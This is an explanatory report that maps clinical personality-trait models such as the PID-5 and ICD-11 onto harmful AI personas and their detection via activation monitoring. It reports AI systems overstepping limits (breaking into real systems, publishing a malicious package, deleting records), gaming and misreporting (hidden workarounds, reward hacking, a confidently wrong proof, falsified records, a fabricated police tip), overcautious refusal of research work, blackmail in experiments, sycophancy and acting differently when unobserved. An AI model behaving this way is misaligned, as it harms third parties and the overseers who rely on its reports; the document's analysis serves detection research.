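# Clinical trait models of personality pathology as a way to describe and detect harmful AI personas

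## What are dimensional models of personality pathology, and what is an AI persona?

Personality pathology is a lasting pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour that impairs a person's life or relationships. Psychiatrists long divided it into separate disorders, such as narcissistic or borderline personality disorder, which a patient either had or did not have. Many clinicians now prefer dimensional models, which rate how strongly a person shows each of a few broad traits. One of these traits is antagonism, the tendency to be manipulative, deceitful, grandiose and callous. Everyone has some degree of antagonism, and in a few people it is high enough to cause serious trouble.

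The outputs of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, express a recognisable character, or persona. That persona sometimes becomes manipulative or cruel, whether by design or by accident, and researchers need a way to describe it. Clinical traits provide terms for this, and possibly a list of things to measure, but nobody appears to have tested a complete clinical trait model as a detector of harmful personas. Most of the evidence comes from two related models: the Big Five, which describes ordinary personality, and the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

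### Why the diagnostic categories lost favour

The American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5) in 2013. Its main part lists ten personality disorders, most with a checklist of criteria and a minimum number that a patient must meet. For borderline personality disorder, the minimum is five out of nine. *The role of identity in the DSM-5 classification of personality disorders* reports that this gives 256 different ways to qualify. There are 126 combinations of exactly five criteria, 84 of six, 36 of seven, 9 of eight and 1 of all nine. Two patients who meet five criteria each may have only one in common, while a patient who meets four does not qualify.

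The disorders also overlap. Clark, Ro and colleagues (2024), in *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence*, interviewed 305 psychiatric outpatients and 302 other residents of the same area whose answers to a short screening test suggested a personality disorder. Thirty people met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder. Of those, 40% also met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, and over a quarter also had obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. Any two criteria for the same disorder correlated at only 0.20 on average, which is low for supposed signs of one condition.

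Clinical practice also suggested that the categories fit patients poorly. Before DSM-5, the most common personality diagnosis was the leftover category, "not otherwise specified". ICD-10, the World Health Organization's counterpart to the DSM, had a similar problem. According to *The new ICD-11 diagnosis of personality disorder in forensic psychiatry*, 95% of patients with a personality disorder diagnosis fell into three ICD-10 categories, one of which was "mixed".

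A working group proposed a dimensional replacement for DSM-5's ten categories of personality disorder, but the American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted in December 2012 to keep the categories. The proposal went into a back section of the manual for "emerging" models, where it remains. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, in force since 2022, abolished the separate personality disorders. The American manual may make a similar change. *DSM-5 Steering Committee Considers Dimensional Approach to Personality Disorders* (2024), published in Psychiatric News in May 2024, reported that a new workgroup wanted a single diagnosis called "personality disorder", rated by severity. In January 2026, the association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) set out a structure for the whole manual in which diagnoses carry levels of severity and clinicians also record features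 that cut across conditions. These plans are not final. Oldham (2026), a psychiatrist who sits on the personality workgroup, wrote in *The Dimensions of Personality* in late August that the group was still developing its recommendations.

### The Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders

The Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders (AMPD), the proposal in the back of the manual, has two main parts. Criterion A rates how impaired a person's functioning is, and Criterion B describes the traits through which that impairment shows.

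Criterion A has four elements, two about the self and two about other people:

- Identity: a clear sense of who one is and where one ends and others begin, accurate self-esteem, and the capacity to tolerate and regulate emotion.
- Self-direction: coherent goals, reasonable personal standards, and productive reflection on one's own experience.
- Empathy: understanding other people's experiences and motives, seeing their point of view, and noticing the effect of one's own actions on them.
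- Intimacy: lasting relationships, a wish for closeness, and cooperation that benefits both sides.

Clinicians rate each of the four elements from 0 (little or no impairment) to 4 (extreme impairment). A diagnosis requires a rating of at least 2 (moderate) on two of them. *The associations between personality functioning (Criterion A) and pathological personality traits*, a 2025 meta-analysis, describes impaired functioning as the core of all personality disorders and the measure of their severity. However, psychologists dispute how well ratings of Criterion A can be distinguished from ratings of the traits.

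Criterion B consists of 25 narrow traits, or facets, grouped into five broad domains. One is antagonism, mentioned above. Negative affectivity includes anxiety, unstable emotion and fear of separation. Detachment includes withdrawal, avoidance of intimacy and lack of pleasure. Disinhibition includes impulsive, irresponsible and distractible behaviour, and psychoticism includes unusual beliefs, odd behaviour and distorted perception. To meet the criterion, a person must have at least one trait in the pathological range.

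A high trait score alone is therefore not a disorder. A boastful, dishonest salesman with good friendships and a steady sense of purpose might score high on antagonism and still not meet Criterion A. The diagnosis also has five further criteria. The impairments and traits must be fairly inflexible across many situations and fairly stable since adolescence or early adulthood, and they must not be better explained by another mental disorder, a drug or illness, or the person's age or culture.

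The AMPD also keeps six named disorders for continuity with the old system, each defined by a set of impairments and traits. These disorders share the faults of the categories they were meant to improve on. In the sample of Clark and colleagues, a third of the people with the AMPD's version of narcissistic personality disorder also had its version of borderline personality disorder. The traits within each disorder had an average correlation of 0.34, so they cohered only a little better than the old criteria. But the traits let a clinician see why these faults occur. The AMPD's antisocial personality disorder is fairly uniform because its traits come from antagonism and disinhibition, two domains that correlate at 0.61. Borderline personality disorder varies more because its traits come from three domains. Despite their differences, the two systems identify largely the same people as having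 some personality disorder.

The advantage of dimensional models comes from the trait profile. Calling a chatbot's persona "narcissistic" or "borderline" in the diagnostic sense would bring back most of the overlap between diagnoses and the variety within them.

### Scoring antagonism on the PID-5

The usual instrument for Criterion B is the Personality Inventory for DSM-5, or PID-5, a questionnaire of 220 statements about oneself. Respondents rate each statement from 0, "very false or often false", to 3, "very true or often true". The scorer reverses the ratings for the few statements where agreement indicates less of the trait. A facet's score is then the mean of its item ratings, and a domain's score is the mean of its three core facet scores.

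For antagonism the three are manipulativeness, with 5 items, deceitfulness, with 10, and grandiosity, with 6. Suppose a respondent's answers add up to 10, 15 and 6 points respectively:

- Manipulativeness = 10 / 5 = 2.0
- Deceitfulness = 15 / 10 = 1.5
- Grandiosity = 6 / 6 = 1.0
- Antagonism = (2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 1.5

The same respondent also answered 14 items on callousness. Suppose those answers totaled 35 points, which gives a facet score of 2.5, close to the maximum. The antagonism score would still be 1.5, just as it would if every callousness answer had been 0, because callousness is not one of the three facets it averages. Two respondents can therefore get identical antagonism scores even if only one of them is indifferent to other people's suffering. If callousness were included as a fourth facet, the indifferent respondent would score 1.75 and the other about 1.13.

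The omission has a statistical reason. *Wherefrom and Whither PD?* (Clark, 2025), a review of research on both diagnostic systems, reports that meta-analyses of 27 studies of the questionnaire's structure support the choice of three core facets for each domain. Callousness, hostility and attention seeking are also associated with antagonism, but less strongly. An older scoring method uses all 25 facets as indicators of the five domains. *Measurement invariance of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5 across sex* compared the two methods in 2,273 people and found that the five domains fitted the data well under both. Antagonism was less distinct under the older method, with hostility, risk taking and a lack of perfectionism all partly loading on it. The three-facet method therefore gives a cleaner measure of antagonism but leaves out a facet that anyone worried about harm would want to know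 about. A study that gives a language model the PID-5 should report the facet scores and the scoring method it used.

The PID-5 covers some kinds of bad behaviour poorly, whichever way it is scored. Clark lists 13 such maladaptive traits. Among them, greediness, domineeringness and rudeness would belong under antagonism, and norm violation under disinhibition.

Whether 1.5 is a high score depends on the comparison group. As a rough comparison, *Reliability and validity of the Hungarian version of the Personality Inventory* reports a mean antagonism score of 0.54 among 588 healthy people, with a standard deviation of 0.45, which puts the imaginary respondent about two standard deviations above the mean. The score looks less unusual compared with the healthy men alone (mean 0.66) and more unusual compared with the healthy women (mean 0.44). The study's 314 patients averaged 0.60 on antagonism,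 barely above the healthy group, although their negative affectivity was nearly double, at 1.63 against 0.85. Presumably people seek treatment for distress far more often than for deceiving others. Antagonism therefore did little to distinguish patients from healthy people, even though it looks like the domain most relevant to a harmful persona.

### ICD-11 and HiTOP

Under ICD-11, a clinician first decides whether a personality disorder is present and, if so, whether it is mild, moderate or severe. "Personality difficulty" is a level below the threshold for a disorder. The clinician can then add any of five optional trait domains. Four of them match domains in the AMPD: negative affectivity, detachment, disinhibition, and dissociality, which the AMPD calls antagonism.

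The fifth domain in ICD-11 is anankastia, which covers perfectionism and rigid control over feeling and behaviour, whereas the fifth in the AMPD is psychoticism. The World Health Organization classifies schizotypal disorder, the condition closest to high psychoticism, with schizophrenia. The two systems are converging on anankastia. In *ICD-11 classification of personality disorder*, a letter signed mostly by people who had worked on the ICD-11 scheme, Kim, Tyrer and colleagues (2026) note that the latest proposal for revising the AMPD adds a compulsivity domain much like anankastia. The proposal also keeps psychoticism, which they would prefer to remove.

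ICD-11 is also much less detailed. It has no formal facets, partly because health workers without psychiatric training must be able to use it. It keeps one remnant of the old categories, an optional "borderline pattern". *The Fate of Borderline Pathology in Dimensional Classification Systems* reports that some members of the group behind ICD-11 now consider this label redundant, because severity together with negative affectivity, disinhibition and dissociality already describes the patients it is applied to.

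The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) covers mental disorder in general. A consortium of researchers proposed it in 2017, building it up from statistics on which symptoms occur together. Its lowest level consists of single symptoms and narrow maladaptive traits. The levels above are, in ascending order, syndromes, subfactors (small groups of related syndromes), six broad spectra, a few still broader groupings, and one general factor for liability to any mental disorder.

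In HiTOP's hierarchy, deceitfulness is a narrow trait within the antagonistic externalising spectrum, which is HiTOP's version of antagonism. That spectrum and the disinhibited externalising spectrum form a broader externalising group. This fits the correlation of 0.61 that Clark and colleagues found between antagonism and disinhibition in the people they interviewed. Detachment has its own spectrum, psychoticism falls under thought disorder, and negative affectivity lies mostly within the internalising spectrum, alongside depression and anxiety. The sixth spectrum covers bodily complaints and has no obvious relevance to software. A detector for harmful personas could look for deceit in particular, antagonism as a whole, or some general badness above both, so researchers have to choose which level to target.

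### The Big Five and the Dark Triad

The five domains of the AMPD resemble the Big Five traits that psychologists use to describe ordinary personality: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier* calls the domains maladaptive derivations of the Big Five. Zavlis, in *Personality disorder is not about personality traits*, matches the domains to the same traits but rejects the idea that a disorder consists of extreme traits. Most of the pairs are well supported. Clark reports that all but four of the 25 facets correspond clearly to measures of the Big Five. The pairing of psychoticism with openness has the weakest support. Some studies have found a small correlation and others almost none, depending largely on whether the researchers took openness to mean intellectual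 curiosity or a taste for the strange.

The Dark Triad comes from research on the general population. Machiavellianism is a cynical and calculating readiness to use people, narcissism is grandiosity and a sense of entitlement, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness. People have each trait to varying degrees, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The AMPD includes psychopathy only as a label that a clinician can add to a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder when the patient is also bold, attention-seeking and low in anxiety.

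| AMPD domain | Core facets | ICD-11 domain | Big Five trait | Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonism | Manipulativeness, deceitfulness, grandiosity | Dissociality | Low agreeableness | All three: scheming in Machiavellianism, grandiosity in narcissism, callousness in psychopathy |
| Disinhibition | Impulsivity, irresponsibility, distractibility | Disinhibition | Low conscientiousness | The impulsive side of psychopathy |
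| Detachment | Withdrawal, intimacy avoidance, anhedonia (lack of pleasure) | Detachment | Low extraversion | No steady link; grandiose narcissism tends the opposite way |
| Negative affectivity | Anxiousness, emotional lability, separation insecurity | Negative affectivity | High neuroticism | No steady link; the bold form of psychopathy goes with low anxiety |
| Psychoticism | Unusual beliefs, eccentricity, perceptual dysregulation | None | Openness (disputed) | None |

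Researchers often use the Short Dark Triad (SD3), by the psychologists Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus, as a quick measure of the Dark Triad. It has 27 statements, nine for each trait, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements are reverse-scored, so an answer of 2 counts as 4. Each trait score is the mean of its nine items. The SD3 is popular in work on language models, probably partly because it is short and easy to paste into a chat window. But as the table's last column shows, it covers antagonism thoroughly, disinhibition in part and the other three domains hardly at all, so SD3 findings about "dark" personas are mostly about antagonism.

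### Personas, drift and induced personas

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Because many kinds of people wrote that text, the model can continue a passage in the voice of a nurse, a swindler or a fictional villain. Developers then train it further to reply consistently as one helpful, polite character. All of these characters, including the default assistant, are called personas. The term describes what the outputs express and does not imply that anything behind them has feelings or a self.

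Persona drift is an unrequested move away from the default character. It can happen during a conversation, as when a chatbot's replies to a lonely user shift over many exchanges from friendly advice to possessive declarations of love. It can also happen through training, when data that a developer chose for a narrow purpose changes the character everywhere else. An induced persona is one that somebody produces on purpose. Whether a persona is induced is a separate question from whether it is harmful. For example, the villain in a story that a user asked for is induced but usually harmless.

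Drift and induction differ in intention, so the same event can be either. A company that trains a model on faulty data and ends up with a hostile assistant has a case of drift, while a laboratory that repeats the training to study the hostile assistant has induced it. Experiments rely heavily on induced personas because researchers then know which replies should show the trait and can check their measurements against that. A monitor in daily use has to detect drift, which may be fainter and may mix several traits, so success with induced personas is encouraging but doesn't guarantee much about how well the monitor will work.

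### How researchers change and read a persona

Prompting is the simplest way to change a persona, and it leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, unchanged. The user, or the company that runs the service, puts instructions or examples into the text that the model processes, and the replies follow them for as long as that text remains in the input. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example conversations, which adjusts the weights so that replies like the examples become more probable. The effect lasts into every later conversation, including those unrelated to the examples.

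The remaining methods work on the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. This list is called the activation, written h. It can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number, and many properties of the text, such as its language or tone, correspond roughly to directions in that space.

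To find the direction for a trait such as deceitfulness, researchers collect two sets of replies, one that shows the trait and one that does not. A common recipe is to put the same questions to the model under two opposite instructions. They record the activations at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The result, v, is the trait direction. It has two uses. Activation steering adds a multiple of it while the model runs, replacing h with

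h + αv

where a positive α pushes the replies towards the trait and a negative one pushes them away from it. If α is too large, the text usually degenerates into nonsense. Monitoring leaves the activity alone and measures how far it already lies along the direction. This is the projection of h on v:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Here h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v.

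For example, a toy model might have activations with two entries. If deceitful replies average (4, 3) and honest ones average (1, −1), the difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Honest replies then project to −0.2 on average and deceitful ones to 4.8. A new reply with activation (2, 1) projects to (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2, somewhat less than halfway from honest to deceitful. Steering that reply with α = 0.5 moves its activation to (3.5, 3) and its projection to 4.5.

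Like a trait score, the projection is a matter of degree, which is the most obvious reason a dimensional scheme might suit language models better than a list of diagnoses. But a questionnaire score depends on what a respondent reports, while a projection depends on whatever differed between two sets of replies. If the deceitful replies were also ruder and longer than the honest ones, v will partly represent rudeness and length, and a monitor built on it will react to both. Psychologists call this problem a lack of discriminant validity, meaning that tests of supposedly different traits fail to distinguish between them.

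A sparse autoencoder approaches the same activations without choosing a trait beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is present in the current token, and b is a constant. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. There may be tens of thousands of directions or more. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and large f values, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one token.

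Features are unlabeled, so researchers name each one by reading the passages on which it is most active. They can test the label by steering the model with the feature's direction and seeing how its replies change. Researchers may find features they weren't looking for, such as one that is active on sarcasm or on the speech of fictional criminals. But the features may not match the traits that clinicians define. Deceitfulness might be spread over dozens of features, or share one with something that no personality questionnaire measures.

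## Which harmful AI behaviours do the clinical traits describe?

Language models have already behaved in ways that resemble some of the AMPD's 25 facets, though other facets make little sense for software. One simple way to match a behaviour to a facet is to ask whether it would raise a clinician's rating of that facet in a person. The developers and journalists who described the incidents below rarely used clinical terms, so the matches are interpretations of their accounts unless a source is credited.

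### Antagonism

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A person who wrote these posts would score higher on hostility and callousness, and probably on attention seeking.

xAI's explanation complicates the match. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including any hate speech, when it should have refused. Musk's version, quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025),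 was that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

If so, the hostile text came from compliance, which is close to the opposite of antagonism. This explanation is convenient for xAI because it shifts some of the blame to users, and it is incomplete. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared unprompted. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had told Grok a few days earlier not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and thinks its training probably contributed too. Whatever the mix of causes, "high antagonism" describes only the posts, so a developer who relied on that label might train the model to be gentler without changing its habit of copying its surroundings.

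Deceitfulness and manipulativeness also have clear counterparts in AI behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, describes cases in which the model hid that it had worked around permissions or had access to the correct answer to a task. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Blackmail is manipulative by definition, and a person who resorted to it would also rate high on callousness.

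Grandiosity and attention seeking are harder to match to AI behaviour. A model can produce boastful text, but in people both facets involve a wish for admiration or special treatment, and Grok's posts show no sign of one. The PID-5's three-facet antagonism score counts grandiosity but not hostility or callousness, so the Grok of July 8 could score as less antagonistic than a boastful but harmless chatbot.

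### Disinhibition

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool

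The company considered the real-world impact minimal. It called most of these behaviours "persistence", which it defined as working around a restriction "instead of stopping" when the task cannot be completed as given (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, needed an email address, but signing up for one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it used a free disposable email service to open an account on PyPI, the main public repository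 for Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic called one of the two faults behind these incidents "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. This is close to the AMPD facet of risk taking, which DSM-5 defines partly as the reckless pursuit of goals regardless of danger. It also fits irresponsibility, which includes carelessness with other people's property. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Its reasoning showed it had recognised the company as real, but it assumed the exercise covered the company's systems and almost never questioned this.

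Disinhibition as a whole fits less well. The DSM-5 definition, as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Personality Traits Play Major Role in the Alternative DSM-5 Model*, describes an "orientation toward immediate gratification" that leads to impulsive behaviour. But each run in these incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the PyPI attack took a long chain of steps, with a new plan whenever one failed. A person who worked like that would get low ratings for impulsivity and distractibility, which are both core facets of disinhibition. Risk taking, the facet that fits best, does not count towards the PID-5 domain score.

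Distractibility may correspond to an agent losing track of its instructions during a long task. This is usually a failure of competence, and developers are already trying to fix it for commercial reasons. If they succeed but recklessness remains, a model's disinhibition score would fall even as the model became more capable of doing damage.

### Negative affectivity

A language model's outputs and internal activity can both follow the pattern of distress, although whether it can feel distress is an open question. Anthropic tracked this pattern in Claude Mythos Preview using directions in the model's activations that represent emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "frustrated". Activity along the directions for negative emotions rose when the model repeatedly failed at a task, often while its reasoning looped.

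In one test, the model had to answer a simple question, but the command-line tool it needed returned no output. It made 847 attempts. Activity along the "frustrated" direction peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed, while activity along the "desperate" direction rose more slowly. The model tried increasingly strange workarounds, such as writing the output into file names, and wrote "This is getting desperate" in a note in its code. Activity along the "sorry" direction rose near the end, as the model repeatedly redrafted an apology.

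In another test, the model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose during its honest attempts and dropped once it settled on proving only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked that approach 56 times, then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

Perseveration, the facet of continuing with something after it has stopped working, describes both transcripts well. *Attachment, Mentalization, and Criterion B of the Alternative DSM-5 Model* places this facet under negative affectivity, alongside anxiousness, emotional lability, hostility, separation insecurity and submissiveness. The "persistence" in Anthropic's October report fits less well, because those models kept the goal but changed the method. If it does count as perseveration, the same workaround falls under two domains, disinhibition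 because it was reckless and negative affectivity because the model didn't stop.

The link from distress to harm is less certain. Anthropic sometimes saw the negative directions become more active before reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. The model's representations of distress may therefore cause some bad behaviour, but an impossible task might cause both. These states also rose and fell within one transcript, whereas a trait is a lasting tendency. To show that a model is high in negative affectivity, researchers would need to find that it enters such states more readily than other models across many kinds of task.

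In what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", the model repeatedly writes a word other than the one it intended, despite acknowledging the mistake, and expresses growing anger. The company estimates that this occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A clinician would find this behaviour striking in a patient, but in the model it may only reflect memorised sequences of text.

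Separation insecurity could plausibly describe a companion chatbot that pleads with its user not to leave, but none of the incidents discussed here involved this behaviour.

### Psychoticism

Chatbots sometimes encourage users' delusions. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Psychogenic Machine* with 16 clinician-written scenarios in which a simulated user gradually develops a delusion over 12 turns. The user came to believe they were a messiah, had found hidden messages or were in a romance with the AI. In half the scenarios, the user stated the belief and any harmful plan openly, and in the other half, the user hid them behind innocent-looking requests. Another language model scored the replies of eight models as 0 if they challenged the delusion, 1 if they neither confirmed nor denied it, and 2 if they agreed with it or elaborated on it.

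The eight models, all now old, averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 1.34. An average near 1 could mean many neutral replies or a mixture of good and terrible ones, but the standard deviation of 0.88 suggests a mixture. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help. The models did worse when the user's intentions were hidden.

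The unusual beliefs in these conversations belong to the user. A model that agrees that one user is the messiah would presumably agree with the next user who claimed to be, and would not raise the subject with someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Au Yeung and colleagues attribute much of the problem to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which they also call "deferential agreeableness". Psychoticism is therefore a poor name for the model's behaviour. It is still useful for describing the conversation's effect on the user, and a monitor could look for delusional content without deciding whether it comes from the user or the model.

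The security incidents provide a better candidate for a false belief held by the model itself. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. In a person, this would look like derealisation, the sense that the world is unreal, which DSM-5 includes in the facet of cognitive and perceptual dysregulation.

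But the prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation, so it was reasonable for them to believe this at first. Anthropic also found signs that Mythos 5 was reasoning towards a convenient answer. When the company showed separate copies of the model one piece of evidence each from the incident, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

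Anthropic called this fault "biased reasoning". It resembles ordinary rationalisation more than psychosis, and the AMPD has no facet for rationalisation. A clinician might note it under deceitfulness or irresponsibility, depending on how much the person seemed to believe their own excuse. For Mythos 5, Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

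The remaining facet, eccentricity, is easy to find in chatbots and mostly harmless.

### Detachment

None of these incidents is a clear case of detachment. The closest involves complaints in November 2026 that Claude models were sabotaging machine learning research. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports from Anthropic's own documentation that Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the complaints to excessive caution. A spokesperson added that the company had deliberately limited some AI research skills when training another model, Claude Fable 5.2.

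The clinical facet of withdrawal concerns withdrawal from other people, so giving up on a task resembles it only a little. The models in these reports continued to converse, and caution or a trained restriction explains why they gave up at least as well as a lack of interest does.

The other facets of detachment are hardly easier to apply. Nobody can yet establish whether a model feels pleasure, so nobody can rate its anhedonia. Most developers want intimacy avoidance in a general assistant. But restricted affectivity, the facet of showing little emotion, would describe a cold, flat reply to a suicidal user, which could do real harm. Such replies may be common and attract little attention, since a chatbot that brushes someone off is less newsworthy than one that praises Hitler.

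### Where sycophancy belongs

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. This kind of sycophancy could fit in three places in the clinical scheme, but each has a problem.

A sycophantic model seems too agreeable, which would put it at the low end of antagonism. However, the PID-5 measures only the high end. Its lowest score, 0, means an absence of manipulation, deceit and grandiosity, so the questionnaire cannot record that someone is too accommodating.

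Submissiveness is a closer match for sycophancy. DSM-5 defines it as adapting one's behaviour to others' wishes, even against one's own interests. The psychiatrist who assessed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic noted a similar "compulsive compliance". But sycophancy mainly harms the user, for example when a model praises a business plan that will lose the user's savings. Submissiveness is also not one of the three core facets of negative affectivity, so even the maximum rating would not change any domain score.

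The last possibility is manipulativeness, since people flatter others to get something from them. The trait would fit a model that was rewarded in training for keeping users pleased, if "getting something" can include a reward that existed only during training. It seems a poor fit for a model that merely agrees too readily.

Submissiveness is probably the best of the three, if researchers report it as a separate score. Otherwise, a sycophantic model would have an excellent profile, with low antagonism and nothing unusual elsewhere. A developer who trained a model only to lower its antagonism score might make it more sycophantic and record the change as an improvement.

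The omission is serious because excessive compliance appears to have contributed to harm in other domains. If xAI and Au Yeung and colleagues are right, excessive compliance led to hostile posts when the surrounding users were hostile and delusional replies when the user was delusional. A clinical profile would record the hostile posts as antagonism and the delusional replies as psychoticism, and could easily miss their shared cause.

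### Fabrication and calm deceit

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

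DSM-5's definition of deceitfulness includes fabrication when relating events, so the false tip fits the wording. But rating a person as deceitful would assume that they meant to mislead the police, and the model may only have been filling in a form with the kind of text such forms usually contain. The invented references that chatbots give to students raise the same difficulty. Neurologists use the term "confabulation" for filling gaps in memory with false details without intending to deceive. It is a sign of brain damage or disease, and personality questionnaires don't measure it.

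A competent, calm deceiver presents the reverse problem, because its intention may be clear while the rest of its profile is unremarkable. In case studies of models working as agents, Anthropic describes altered records, a hidden code change, a mislabeled transcript and the coaching of a human proxy. An agent could do all of this politely, carefully and without showing distress. If it got the maximum PID-5 rating of 3 for deceitfulness and 0 for both manipulativeness and grandiosity, its antagonism score would be (0 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 1.0. That is only about one standard deviation above the average of the healthy Hungarian sample, and many ordinary people score higher.

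The break-ins had almost the opposite profile. Anthropic found much recklessness in them and no attempt to conceal evidence. Scoring each facet separately would preserve this difference, which a single harmfulness score would blur. The two faults need different safeguards, because logs of an agent's actions would expose a reckless agent fairly quickly, but an agent that falsifies records might also falsify the logs.

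The table rates how well each behaviour fits its domain as a whole, and notes where a single facet fits better.

| Domain | Behaviour | Case | Strength of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonism | Hostile and callous posts | Grok, July 2025 | Strong for the text, weak for the apparent cause |
| Antagonism | Concealment and falsified records | Claude Mythos Preview's cover-ups; Anthropic's case studies of agents | Strong for deceitfulness, moderate for the domain |
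| Disinhibition | Working around restrictions; reckless attacks on real systems | Claude models, reports of September and October 2026 | Moderate: risk taking and irresponsibility fit, impulsivity does not |
| Negative affectivity | Repeated attempts with signs of desperation | Claude Mythos Preview's 847 attempts with a broken tool | Moderate: perseveration fits, but the link to harm is uncertain |
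| Negative affectivity | Sycophancy | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weak: only submissiveness fits, and the domain score omits it |
| Psychoticism | Confirming delusions | Eight models with simulated users, 2025 | Weak: the beliefs are the user's |
| Psychoticism | Treating the real internet as a simulation | Claude Mythos 5 | Weak: closer to rationalisation |
| Detachment | Abandoning research tasks | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Very weak: caution or training explains it as well |
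| No clear domain | Fabrication without evident intent | Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip, July 2026 | Matches the wording of deceitfulness only |

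## What happens when models take clinical tests and interviews?

An outside observer has to judge which facet an incident fits. Some researchers have assessed language models more directly, by giving them the tests that clinicians give to people. Most have used tests of anxiety, depression or ordinary personality, and few have used the PID-5.

### The PID-5 on early GPT models

*Mind the (AI) Gap* (Hamalwa, 2024) gave the PID-5 to GPT-4 and three versions of GPT-3.5, all now obsolete. Each model received the test's 220 statements in batches of ten, with the same instructions every time. Hamalwa scored the answers by the three-facet method and compared them with published norms for people.

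Two versions of GPT-3.5 had the most extreme scores. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored highest of the four models on negative affectivity, antagonism, disinhibition and psychoticism. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 scored lowest on antagonism, disinhibition and detachment, and its lowest-scoring facets included callousness, deceitfulness and irresponsibility. Differences in how OpenAI trained the two versions may explain the gap, but chance could have contributed, because Hamalwa used a temperature of 1, at which a model can answer the same question differently each time.

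Some scores exceeded human norms, notably for anxiousness, emotional lability and manipulativeness. Hamalwa then linked the profiles to particular disorders. Both the chat version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct scored high on anxiousness, eccentricity and emotional lability, which Hamalwa matched to borderline and schizotypal personality disorder. GPT-4 scored high on anxiousness, hostility and impulsivity, which suggested borderline and paranoid tendencies.

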